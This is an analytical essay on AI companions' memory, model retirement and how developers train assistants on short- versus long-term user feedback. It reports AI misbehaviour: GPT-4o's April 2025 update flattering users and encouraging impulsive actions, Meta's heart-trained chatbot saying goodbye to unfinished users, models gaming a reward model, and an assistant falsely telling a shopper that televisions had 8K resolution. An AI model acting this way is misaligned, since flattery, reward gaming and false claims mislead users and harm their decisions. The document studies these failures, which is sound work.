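Losing an AI companion seems harder to bear when people don't know whether the loss is final. In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) studied posts about endings in five Reddit forums on AI companions. They used a language model to find candidates among 307,717 posts. People who thought a change could be undone often got stuck trying to fix the companion, while those who had chosen to end the relationship showed more closure. They also found that no major companion platform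 had deliberately designed how such relationships end.

### Moving memories to another provider

A user who dislikes a change can leave and take some of the memory along. *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026) describes two ways to move it to Gemini, which Google introduced on 26 March 2026. For a memory import, the user pastes a prompt from Gemini into the old assistant. The old assistant then writes a summary of its memory of the user, which the user pastes into Gemini. For a full import, the user downloads the chat history from the old provider and uploads it to Gemini as a ZIP file.

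Users can import chats from other AI platforms into Gemini in files of up to 5 gigabytes each, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*. The tool works only with adults' personal accounts, and not in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. Google uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training its models.

Anthropic already had a similar memory import. *Import and export your memory from Claude* includes a prompt that asks the old assistant to list everything it has stored, word for word where possible: instructions about how to respond, personal details, projects, tools, preferences and corrections. The prompt then asks whether the list is complete. Anthropic calls the feature experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work.

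In both memory imports, the old assistant writes the export, so any mistakes in its memory are carried over, and it may leave things out. In Google's demonstration, the pasted text describes itself as "a durable synthesis" of the user's memories. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, objects that such a log contains more of what a system decided the user meant than of what the user said. The ZIP file avoids much of this problem because it contains the conversations themselves.

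The loan warning could get lost in several ways. Anthropic's prompt has no category for things the assistant has agreed to do. "Warn me before I take out another one" might be exported as an instruction or as "any other stored context", but if the old assistant recorded only "has two loans", it will export only that. Claude might then drop it as a personal matter. A ZIP file would bring the March conversation to Gemini, but Gemini would still have to find the request when the user mentions a car. Neither company's instructions mention reminders scheduled in the old product, so users should recreate any they have. No import transfers the old model's weights, so the new assistant may judge the same facts differently.

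### Deleting a memory that contains a promise

A user who deletes a memory may not mean to cancel a promise recorded in it. Someone who opens the entry "warn before any new borrowing" and deletes it has released the assistant from that promise. But a user who clears the whole memory before lending a laptop to a relative may only have wanted to hide their debts, and may still expect the warning.

The company should delete everything in both cases. Secretly keeping a copy of the promise would betray the user's trust more seriously than missing a warning would. If the company lists the open commitments before deleting them, it can offer to keep a bare version of each. For example, an assistant can follow "Warn before any new borrowing" without knowing the number of loans or the reason for the worry. Users who remove sensitive lines from an export before importing it can also keep a bare version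 of the commitments.

Partial deletion causes other problems. If the user deletes the March chat but keeps the note, B can no longer check whether "another one" meant only the next loan. Deleting only the note leaves the chat searchable, so a later search may bring back a request the user thought was gone.

### Who owes the warning after the change

If B says nothing in September, the model that made the promise, the persona the user was dealing with, or the company may have broken it.

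If the model owes the warning, the obligation ended when the company retired A in July, and B wrongs nobody by staying silent. This is hard to accept, because nobody told the user in March that the promise would last only as long as A did. The user may not even know which model made the promise, since ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a chat. The promise was also stored only in the transcript and the note, never in A's weights.

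The persona is a more natural answer for people who, like Rui's companion, have given the assistant a name. If B keeps the same name and manner, the same character still owes the warning, which is the right result in September. But ChatGPT lets users change its tone, for instance to "Friendly", and nobody would think that doing so cancels the warning. This answer also implies that a user can bind a company that never agreed to anything by recreating the persona on its service. And a persona can't restore a lost note or compensate the user for a bad loan.

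The company answer fits the example best. The company ran both models, chose when to retire A and held the note throughout. When a bank adviser retires, the customer's instructions stay on file, and the bank is responsible if the next adviser ignores them. Likewise, B has to give the warning, and the company is responsible if it doesn't. Even the users who mourned GPT-4o as a friend complained to OpenAI, and one wrote "This feels cruel, Sam" to its chief executive, Sam Altman.

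A company could fairly object that it never approved the promise, since models make all sorts of promises and no company can be bound by "I'll always be here for you." A reasonable limit is that the company owes the user whatever its product could do when the model made the promise. If a later change makes that impossible, the company owes the user notice, early enough to make other arrangements. If the product couldn't do what was promised even at the time, the company owes the user a correction. This is an argument about fairness, and a court might decide differently depending on the terms of service.

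If the obligation belongs to the company, Google doesn't inherit OpenAI's when a user moves to Gemini. The imported line is a new request, and Gemini should either accept it or say that it can't help. If a company shuts down its service, as Soulmate's developer did, nobody remains to give the warning, so the company's last duty is to tell users in time and let them take their records with them.

### What companies say about retiring models

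In its January 2026 announcement, OpenAI promised to "always be clear about what's changing and when", but it set no minimum notice. It gave GPT-4o's users about two weeks' notice, compared with three months for its GPT-5 models. Organisations get more help, as OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a setting that keeps selected older models available to them for a limited period.

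Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and the ten announcements listed on its *Model deprecations* page gave between 60 and 189 days. But the promise is to customers who build products on Anthropic's models, and the page doesn't extend it to people chatting in the Claude app.

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of all publicly released models for at least as long as it exists. Anthropic also interviews each model before retirement and records any preferences, but doesn't commit to acting on them. It could use the preserved weights to bring a model back one day, but users can't talk to a model while it is in storage. Anthropic says it can't keep every model available because the cost rises roughly in line with the number it serves. It made an exception for Claude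 Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026 but still offers to paying users. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* doesn't commit Anthropic to doing the same for other models.

None of these policies covers promises models have made to users. A 60-day notice period is about a third of the time between March and September, so a company could announce and complete A's retirement while the loan warning was still pending. Before the switch, the company could test whether B acts on A's notes and show users which of their open requests B can't carry out.

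## What feedback commercial training uses, and over what span of time

When a user asks in March for a loan warning in September and the assistant answers "I will," the user may give the reply a thumbs-up. The developer then has a record that somebody liked the answer, but nobody can know until September whether the assistant will give the warning. By then, the developer may already have used the rating to help train another model.

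Developers can use such feedback as a reward in training, to help decide whether to release a new version, or to tell product planners what users want. A measure that runs for months may never be used in training, so the table lists when each judgement arrives separately from what the developer does with it.

| Feedback | What it judges | When it arrives | Disclosed or reported use |
|---|---|---|---|
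| Annotators' ratings | One reply, or a choice between two | While the developer collects training data | Trains the model (Meta's chat characters) |
| Judgements against written principles | One reply, or a choice between two | During training | Trains the model (OpenAI, Anthropic) |
| Thumbs up or down | One reply | As soon as the user reacts | Trained the April 2025 version of GPT-4o; informs OpenAI's launches |
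| Heart reactions | One reply | As soon as the user reacts | Trained test versions of Meta AI |
| Whether the user writes back | One reply | Within ten minutes | Helps select training examples (Meta's chat characters) |
| Users' choices between two answers | Two replies | On the spot | Informs OpenAI's launches; trained GPT-4o, according to press reports |
| Live comparison of versions | A whole model | After a week at Meta; OpenAI gives no length | Informs launches |
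| Return visits | A person's use of the product | After a day, a week or a month | OpenAI watches them; press reports say they influenced a launch |

The second row needs some explanation. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company's rewards take into account whether an answer fits the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave. It doesn't say whether people or models make that judgement. Anthropic's constitutional AI, a method published in 2022, uses a model to pick the response that better fits a written principle. A model can judge responses quickly and without fatigue, but like a human rater, it can't check a later reply that hasn't been written yet.

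### How Meta trains on single replies

Of these companies, Meta has published the most detail on how it trains on feedback. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the models behind the AI characters that people can create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta set out to make these social products more engaging. The main reward came from a model trained on annotators' choices. The annotators read the character's description and the conversation so far, then chose the more engaging of two replies.

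In the reinforcement learning stage, Meta gives the model part of a conversation and trains it only on its next reply. The reward model scores that reply based on the instructions, the character's description and the conversation so far. The score doesn't depend on the user's actual response or on the next session.

Meta also trained models to predict what users would do after a reply, such as giving a thumbs up or continuing the conversation within ten minutes. Those two predictions helped select training examples, but Nie and colleagues judged such signals unsuitable as direct rewards. Users often gave a thumbs up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question, so the prediction favoured long answers over questions. They also tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and pleasantries are common. A reward based on thumbs up would tend to discourage the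 clarifying question that the loan user needed in March, about whether car finance counts as a loan.

The slowest feedback in Meta's process took a week. For each model update, Meta gave the new version to a random group of users, usually 10 per cent of traffic, and compared them with a group of the same size using the current version. Engagement breadth is the average share of periods in the week in which each user was active. If the periods are days, someone who chats on three days scores 3/7. Engagement depth is the average amount of engagement among people who used the product at all. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch improved on the previous model, by up to 8.8 per cent in breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth.

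The eighth version shows how a reward can mislead even over a week. A reward model trained on user conversations preferred its replies to the previous version's 70.7 per cent of the time, an unusually good result. In live use, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9 per cent. Meta now treats a win rate above 65 per cent as a warning that the model has learned to write replies that score well on the reward model instead of replies that users like. The live test caught this error because it measured engagement, which the reward was supposed to predict, but it would not have caught a character that kept people engaged by flattering them.

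### Hearts and the second week

In another project, Meta did use a reaction as a reward. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of the Meta AI chatbot to attract Love reactions, the hearts that users can attach to replies. They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. The odds that a new user was active between days 8 and 14 were 8 per cent higher when hearts made up a ten-point larger share of that user's first-day feedback measure.

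The regression links hearts, which users give in seconds, to whether they are active a week later, but the link is weak. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 per cent of new users are active in their second week. With a ten-point rise in the heart rate, the odds of being active would be 1.08 times as high, rising from 0.667 to 0.72, which corresponds to 41.9 per cent of users. But only about 0.1 per cent of Meta AI's messages receive a heart, so a ten-point rise would be roughly a hundredfold increase. The most heavily trained version raised the rate by 28 per cent, from 0.1 to 0.128 per cent of messages, or 0.028 points. If the regression applied to that rate, and if hearts caused people to stay, it would predict about five more returning users in every 100,000.

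The same version became cheerier, but its average helpfulness score fell by 16 per cent and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. It also used the word "bye" in 2.8 per cent of its responses, up from 0.72 per cent, because people often give hearts to farewells. In some conversations it repeatedly said goodbye to users who hadn't finished. A milder version gained 9.7 per cent more hearts, but its helpfulness fell by 4 per cent.

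Han and colleagues trained the model on hearts and used second-week visits only to choose hearts as the training signal. They also considered more distant signals, including whether a user returns the next day, but warn that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model. They list retention and trust among the signals to explore in future.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

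OpenAI had already shown what can happen when training gives too much weight to users' quick reactions. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

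The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It believes they weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose training adds two scores, one from the primary reward and one from predicted thumbs:

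R = (1 − w) × primary + w × thumbs

A frank reply scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.4 on thumbs. A flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. With w = 0.2, the frank reply wins by 0.72 to 0.66. With w = 0.4, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.64, although neither reply has changed and the primary reward still prefers the frank one. (These figures are invented, and OpenAI has not published its weights.)

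Before the launch, the model did well on offline tests, which OpenAI runs on prepared prompts, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company launched the model because of the good test results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

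OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. It promised to revise its feedback to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. The second, on 2 May, concentrated on how rewards were balanced and on gaps in testing.

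Both explanations can be true, but they call for different fixes. Giving less weight to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would have reduced the flattery, but it wouldn't have shown OpenAI how satisfied users were a month later. OpenAI would need a way to measure long-term satisfaction before it could give it weight in training. In its May account, OpenAI promises tests for sycophancy, more attention to expert testers, an optional early trial for users, and a rule that bad behaviour can block a launch even when the metrics look good. It doesn't specify a measure of long-term satisfaction.

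In its May account, OpenAI also reported that a user's memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly. That was a cautious reading at the time, and the later experiments with memory profiles also found large differences between models. It's impossible to tell from the episode how much memory contributed, because the update changed memory and feedback together.

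A New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), gives a less favourable account of the launch decision. It drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a version known internally as HH became the favourite in live comparisons because its users returned more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that it was too sycophantic, but management released it anyway.

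This is compatible with OpenAI's own account, which lists usage patterns among its measures in live comparisons. If the report is right, users returned more often to a model that OpenAI withdrew within days. The summary doesn't give the length of the comparison, so "returned more often" may describe a few days of use rather than a lasting habit.

### Return visits as a measure of success

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also says that the company pays attention to "whether you return daily, weekly, or monthly", because returning shows that people find ChatGPT useful.

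Monthly returns cover the period in which trust grows and promises have to be kept, but the statement doesn't say that OpenAI rewards the model for them. A company can track return visits to plan server capacity, forecast subscriptions or compare two versions without using them for training. According to The Decoder's summary, daily and weekly return rates became key success metrics under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, but this too describes a business target.

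Return visits are also weak evidence that the assistant deserved the user's trust. The loan user might open ChatGPT every week from March to September for recipes and spreadsheets. The number of visits would be high whether or not the assistant gave the warning, because a user who never notices that the warning is missing has no reason to leave. Another user might pay off both loans with the assistant's help, stop visiting because they need no more advice, and be counted as a loss. OpenAI partly acknowledges this when it says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked.

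Return visits are some evidence that an assistant is useful, since many people would leave if ChatGPT kept giving them the wrong train times. But an assistant that holds two years of somebody's notes is a nuisance to replace, and return visits could rise for that reason alone.

Return visits can also shape a model without being used as a reward. If a developer trains four versions and releases the one whose users come back most, return visits determine which weights everyone gets. Meta did something similar with its one-week tests, switching to a different training algorithm after the new one produced 1.52 per cent more engagement breadth in a live comparison. This selection pushes successive versions towards whatever the developer counts, but it is slow and crude, because each test yields one choice between whole models and doesn't show which replies brought people back.

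Press reports suggest that OpenAI combined a fast reward with a slower measure in this way. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) covered the "code red" that OpenAI's chief executive declared that December. In a passage that the blogger ziyunli quotes, people involved in training say that GPT-4o learned from users' choices between two answers, which ChatGPT requested millions of times a day. They called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". In the part that Low (2025) reposts, the article says that training on user feedback significantly raised engagement, measured by daily active users. OpenAI took this increase as evidence that the training had worked.

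Other products that depend on repeat visits also separate the feedback they train on from the measures they use to check results. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a Pinterest recommendation system that learns from rewards based on what people do after a recommendation. Pinterest also tracks daily, weekly and monthly active users, but it uses those figures to check whether the rewards led to lasting use.

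In its August statement, OpenAI said it had changed how it used feedback since the GPT-4o episode and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". That commitment addresses the right problem, but it includes no specific measure, and the work was still in progress.

### "The model is then rewarded"

In its June 2026 announcement, OpenAI writes of its factual recall test that "the model is then rewarded" if it uses the relevant context correctly. This wording could suggest that memory already has its own training reward.

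"Rewarded" here seems to mean only that the answer earns a point in an evaluation. The passage appears under the heading "How we evaluate memory", the sentence before it is about constructing an "eval", and the one after it reports how the new system did "in this evaluation". The word does suggest training to anyone who works on these models, and OpenAI uses "reward signals" in that sense in its account of the GPT-4o update.

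The wording is unclear, but it more likely refers to scoring. If OpenAI instead trained the model on prompts like those in the test, part of the published rise in factual recall may come from that training, and the improvement in everyday chats could be smaller.

Neither reading gives the model feedback over months. A question in June may depend on a fact from a January chat, but a grader can mark the answer as soon as the model writes it. Immediate grading is enough for a question about which flash fits the user's camera, because the right answer already exists, but it can't show whether the user was still happy with the purchase by autumn.

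### Not disclosed and not done

None of the rewards described here depends on what happens in a later session, but some companies may use undisclosed ones that do. Training methods are commercial secrets, and a developer has little reason to publish a reward that works better than its competitors'.

For Meta, there is some direct evidence. Han and colleagues explicitly left retention and trust to future work. Nie and colleagues describe training on single replies, with better methods for whole conversations still to come. These statements are good evidence about those two projects at the time, but not about Meta's other work or what it has done since.

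OpenAI's practice is less clear. In April 2025 it promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily, and in August it was still improving its measures. It may since have built a training reward from follow-up surveys or later chats, or it may have used long-term results only to choose between versions of a model. The statements discussed here are consistent with either.

According to Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company may train on chats and coding sessions if users send feedback through buttons such as thumbs up or down, or otherwise allow it. A user who opts in could therefore supply months of sessions, but permission to train on them doesn't mean that Anthropic links them into one history or uses a session in September to judge a reply from March. Google's use of imported chats for training leaves the same question open.

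System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, need similar care. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports safety results for single requests and for conversations with several turns, but even a conversation with thirty turns is one session. Even a test covering six months of sessions would not show how the developer trained the model.

Slow feedback does reach models through developers, who use what they learn from a tested or released model to change a later one. In the card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reports that the models had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It largely fixed this with new instructions in the Claude app, and said it was working on the problem in training future models. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it had taken account of some users' preference for GPT-4o's warmth when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.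 This process can correct a general fault over several months, but it won't identify which of a model's replies in March led one user to miss a warning in September.

A developer could clear up much of the uncertainty without fully revealing its methods. For each reward, it could publish the longest possible delay between a reply and its evaluation, and whether the evaluation draws on any later session.

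## Training across several sessions, and the obstacles to using real long-term outcomes

A developer could write a short formula that rewards an assistant for how well it serves someone over six months, but collecting enough histories and working out which replies made the difference would be much harder. Researchers have therefore trained assistants on several sessions at a time using signals that arrive sooner.

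### A score for the whole history

Suppose a user and an assistant have K sessions. Session k starts with the stored memory M_k and produces a transcript T_k. A memory step then combines the two into the memory for the next session:

M_{k+1} ~ u_θ(· | M_k, T_k)

The sign ~ means "is drawn from", and u_θ gives the probability of each possible new memory. u depends on θ when the model being trained writes the memory itself, but not when a separate, fixed program writes it.

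The history is H = (T_1, …, T_K), and R(H) is one score for all of it. For the user with two loans, R could be 1 if the assistant gave the warning in September and 0 if it didn't. It could also use facts from outside the chats, such as a missed payment. Training tries to raise the average score,

J(θ) = E[R(H)]

where E is the average over all the histories that could arise when a model with weights θ talks to users. The policy gradient gives the direction in which to change the weights:

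∇_θ J = E[(R(H) − b) × (Σ_k Σ_j ∇_θ log p_θ(y_{k,j} | I, M_k, T_{k,j}) + Σ_k ∇_θ log u_θ(M_{k+1} | M_k, T_k))]

The symbol ∇_θ is the change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. The term y_{k,j} is the j-th reply in session k, and T_{k,j} is the transcript of that session before the reply. As in the earlier formula, I is the developer's instructions and p_θ is the probability the model gives to a reply. The sums Σ run over all sessions k and all replies j. The baseline b is the average score of comparable histories.

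Training makes every reply and memory entry in a history more likely if the history scores above the baseline, and less likely if it scores below.

The formula has no term for the user's messages, because the weights don't directly determine what people write. A developer therefore needs sample histories but no theory of how users behave. The user's messages in those histories can come from people or from a user simulator, a language model that plays the user, but the assistant's messages have to come from the model in training.

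### One verdict for 300 replies

Suppose a history has 20 sessions with 15 replies each, and R is 0 because the assistant never gave the loan warning. The mistake could be in session 20, where the assistant compared two car loans without giving the warning. It could also be in session 3, where the assistant didn't ask what counted as a loan, or in a memory update that dropped the request. The formula multiplies the terms for all 300 replies by the same number, so a correct answer about train times becomes less likely along with the mistake.

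This is the credit assignment problem, the problem of working out which earlier actions caused a later outcome. With enough histories it solves itself, because good answers about trains turn up in successful and unsuccessful histories alike and their effects cancel out. But it can take a lot of histories. Suppose that asking a clarifying question in session 3 raises the chance of a good verdict from 50 to 60 per cent. With 100 histories that contain the question and 100 that don't, the margin of error on the difference is

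1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ 0.14

which is larger than the effect. With 400 of each, the margin falls to about 0.07, and the effect would usually show. Those 800 histories contain 240,000 replies, all to learn the value of one question. (The percentages are invented.)

A developer can reduce the problem by scoring each session as well. If r_k is the score for session k, the replies in that session can be judged by

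G_k = r_k + γ r_{k+1} + γ² r_{k+2} + …

This leaves out earlier sessions, which those replies could not have affected. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later sessions count. With γ = 0.9, a result 19 sessions later counts for about 14 per cent of its value (0.9^19). A low γ removes much of the noise from unrelated sessions, but also most of the reward for keeping a promise made months ago.

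Recommendation systems use the same kind of objective. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (Xia, Peng and Wang, 2026) uses the discounted sum of clicks or ratings over a series of recommendations. Xia, Peng and Wang train their system in a simulator built from logged behaviour because live feedback is expensive. In their experiments, "long-term" means until the end of one simulated session, including the point when the user gives up and leaves.

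### MultiSessionCollab

*MULTISESSIONCOLLAB* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) came closer to studying a growing relationship. In its benchmark, each simulated user works with the same assistant for 20 sessions, each on a new problem in mathematics, logic, general knowledge or medicine.

The language model Llama-3.3-70B plays the user. It receives a persona, three preferences about how the assistant should behave, and a problem that the assistant can't see. For example, one user might want short answers with the main points at the end. The simulated user describes the problem and keeps a draft answer, also hidden from the assistant. If a reply is helpful and respects the preferences, the user improves the draft. If it breaks a preference, the user corrects the assistant and leaves the draft unchanged. The session ends when the user is satisfied or after ten exchanges.

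The assistant then writes a note, called a reflection, on what the session revealed about the user's preferences, and uses it to update its memory. The next session starts with the whole memory in the model's instructions, and at each turn another step picks out the most relevant parts.

To train the reflections, Mehri and colleagues used the user's corrections as an answer key. A judging model compares a reflection r with ε, the set of messages in which the user enforced a preference, and scores how fully the reflection covers them without inventing anything. A smaller check rewards the right format:

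R(r, ε) = R_coverage(r, ε) + R_format(r)

They then applied Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that replaces the baseline b with a comparison inside a small group. The model writes several reflections on the same transcript, and the judge scores each one. The advantage of reflection i is

A_i = (R_i − mean) / (standard deviation)

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group. If four reflections score 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.28, so their advantages are 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the first reflection more likely and the last one less likely. If all four score the same, the model learns nothing from them.

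The training sessions used different simulated users and problems from those in the test. The table shows averages over all 20 sessions and five sets of problems. Corrections are the number of times per session that the user had to enforce a preference.

| Model | Memory | Problems solved | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | None | 36.2% | 2.67 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Untrained reflections | 35.2% | 2.62 |
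| Qwen-2.5-7B | Trained reflections | 39.6% | 2.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 34.0% | 2.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Untrained reflections | 35.5% | 2.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Trained reflections | 36.8% | 1.85 |

Memory did not help Qwen until the model learned to write better reflections. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from GRPO, because both models first learned from example reflections and the table does not separate the effects of the two stages.

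Mehri and colleagues also tracked progress from session to session. For Llama-3.3-70B, which they didn't train to write reflections, memory reduced corrections and shortened conversations. These gains grew fastest over the first five sessions and levelled off in the last ten. Memory's advantage in problems solved tended to grow, but it was close to zero in some sessions.

The benchmark makes preferences matter more than they do in real life, since a real student can learn from an explanation that is too long. The simulated users also state their preferences openly and never change them. They behaved too erratically on coding tasks, so the benchmark includes none. In a separate study, 19 people took on a set of preferences and held three sessions in a row with each version of the assistant. By the third session, the median coding conversation took 6 turns with memory and 10 without. That agrees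 with the simulations, but the study lasted only about an hour and a half per person.

The benchmark runs for 20 sessions, but the reward covers only one. The judge scores a reflection as soon as the session ends, so the next session can't affect the score. The reward also depends only on corrections. If the loan user said "Warn me before I take out another one" and the assistant agreed, there would be no correction, so a reflection that left out the request would not score lower.

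### Learning from past chats and from the next message

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used messages from real people, starting with WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27 per cent of the user messages in it repeated a request with feedback, such as asking for more detail. In one of their two methods, the model rewrites the unsatisfactory reply using that feedback and is trained to prefer the rewrite.

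The other method doesn't need a user to complain. A language model condenses each user's past conversations into a persona, which may record, for example, that the user likes answers with statistics. The model in training writes 64 replies to a request, and a reward model scores each one as r(y | x, p), where y is the reply, x the conversation so far and p the persona. Training then makes the highest-scoring reply more likely relative to the lowest-scoring one.

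Months of chats can go into p, but nothing that happens after the reply affects the reward. A model trained this way could learn that the loan user likes short answers and numbers, and still receive the full reward for a short, numerical comparison of car loans that leaves out the warning.

The training data also contain a mismatch between the users' messages and the assistant's replies. Jin and colleagues wanted to avoid training on ChatGPT's writing, so they kept the users' messages and had a Llama model write new replies to fit around them. A user who wrote "Could you provide more details?" was complaining about a reply that is no longer in the data. The method still improved personalisation in their tests, and a human study gave similar results. The work shows that ordinary conversations contain usable feedback about replies, but it doesn't show how the users fared afterwards.

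*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) describes VARS, a system that trains a small set of numbers for each user while keeping the language model's weights fixed. VARS stores preferences as notes. It gives each user a long-term vector that persists between sessions and a short-term vector that starts from zero each session. Both vectors affect which notes the system retrieves.

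The reward comes from the user's next message. Words such as "thanks" or "continue" count in favour, while "incorrect" or "redo" counts as −1. If the subject has changed, the reward shrinks, because the new message may not be about the last reply. A second rule estimates how much the search was to blame. If the search found a relevant note but the user still complains, the system treats the complaint as probably due to the model misusing the note, and changes the vectors only a little. When the researchers removed this rule, the vectors grew too large and drifted, so rough credit assignment mattered even over a single message.

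A test of VARS used 60 simulated users, each over 60 sessions. VARS solved 55.2 per cent of the problems, compared with 54.4 per cent for an assistant that wrote reflections and 54.3 per cent for one without memory. Its lead over reflections wasn't statistically significant. Fewer sessions ran out of time than with reflections (26.4 against 28.8 per cent), and users wrote slightly less. The long-term vector accumulates updates across all 60 sessions, but each update is based on one message, and a user may write "thanks" just as readily after a flattering answer as after a good one.

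### Teaching a model what to store

Other researchers train the step that writes memories. The reward for this step could be delayed until someone needs the memory, which is when its usefulness becomes clear. *DeltaMem* (2026) doesn't wait, and bases 80 per cent of the reward on how the memory after a session compares with a target memory generated in advance. The remaining 20 per cent covers the format and whether the model found the existing entries it needed to change.

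In *Learning to Remember* (2026), the model processes a long text in several memory-writing sessions and then answers questions. Each session receives the average score of the answers, plus a smaller reward for valid tool calls. This connects memory writing to later success, but a session that stored a vital fact gets the same answer score as one that stored nothing useful. *Mem-α* (2025) also gives all the writing steps the same score for correct answers, though it adds separate checks, including a model that judges the content of the memory.

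*Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (Fei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Tencent that reads conversations in chunks of about ten turns and trains on up to five chunks at a time. The model produces eight alternative series of updates from the same starting memory. A search then retrieves entries from each resulting memory, a second model uses them to answer test questions, and a third model grades the answers. The second and third models stay fixed, so better scores must come from better memories.

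Some questions cover a single chunk. Others need facts from several, and for those the grader records which facts the answer recovered and where each one came from. Suppose chunk 2 says that the user has two loans, and chunk 5 says that one is now paid off. Asked how many loans remain, the answering model says two. Chunk 2 gets credit because its fact survived, and chunk 5 gets none. The score for a chunk is

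s = recall + 2 × outcome − 0.3 × growth

where recall is the score on the chunk's own questions, outcome is its share of the recovered facts, and growth is a penalty for storing too much. "Trap" questions about trivial remarks also cost the model points if it stored them. GRPO then compares the eight versions of each chunk separately, so one version can earn credit for chunk 2 and lose it for chunk 5.

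After training, the model averaged 55.5 per cent across four memory systems, up from 47.7 before and slightly ahead of the much larger Claude Opus 5 at 54.6. One of the four systems wasn't used in training. Fei and colleagues didn't test the same training without divided credit, so nobody knows how much dividing the credit contributed. Training also can't correct a mistake in one group of chunks that causes problems in a later group.

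The method can trace credit because each question has a known answer with known sources. That is true of "How many loans does the user have?" but not of "Has this assistant been good for the user?" The training questions are also direct, and the reminder tests showed that a model can answer a direct question about something and still fail to bring it up at the right moment. Training of this kind could help the assistant keep the loan request in memory until September, but it would have to learn to act on the request by some other means.

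### Simulated hindsight

A developer can simulate a plausible outcome and ask for a rating afterwards, instead of waiting for a real one. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, did this for shopping advice, restaurant recommendations and course advising. In one shopping example, a customer needed an 8K television, but none of the three on offer had 8K resolution. A model trained on ratings given straight after the conversation told the customer that two of them did, while a model trained on ratings given after the simulated outcome said that none did.

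In the hindsight version, the simulated customer rates the advice only after deciding what to buy and learning from a language model whether the product meets the requirement. With immediate ratings, training raised satisfaction but lowered the real value of the purchases.

Liang and colleagues tested the two trained models on 200 people in shopping scenarios. Value is −1 if the customer buys a product that fails their requirement, 0 if they buy nothing, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

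| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People could hardly tell the two models apart before the outcome. This is the section's clearest evidence that the timing of a rating can change what a model learns.

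The simulated outcome doesn't have to be perfect to remove the incentive to deceive, because the simulator ignores the assistant's claims. A model gains nothing by calling a television 8K if the simulator checks the product list. But if the simulator wrongly assumed that people always repay shop credit on time, it could train an assistant to recommend credit too readily, even with no incentive to deceive. The result of a savings plan is also harder to determine than a television's resolution, because it depends on months of wages, illnesses and changes of mind. Liang and colleagues accept that such longer processes would need a more adaptive simulation.

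| Work | What the trained part works from | What earns the reward | Longest wait for the reward | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehri and colleagues | One transcript | A reflection that covers the user's corrections | End of the session | Simulated |
| Jin and colleagues | The conversation and a persona from past chats | A reply that suits the persona, or a rewrite after feedback | The next message | Real messages, regenerated replies |
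| Hao and colleagues | The latest message and stored preferences | The wording of the next message | The next message | Simulated |
| *DeltaMem* | One session and the current memory | A memory close to a target | End of the session | None live |
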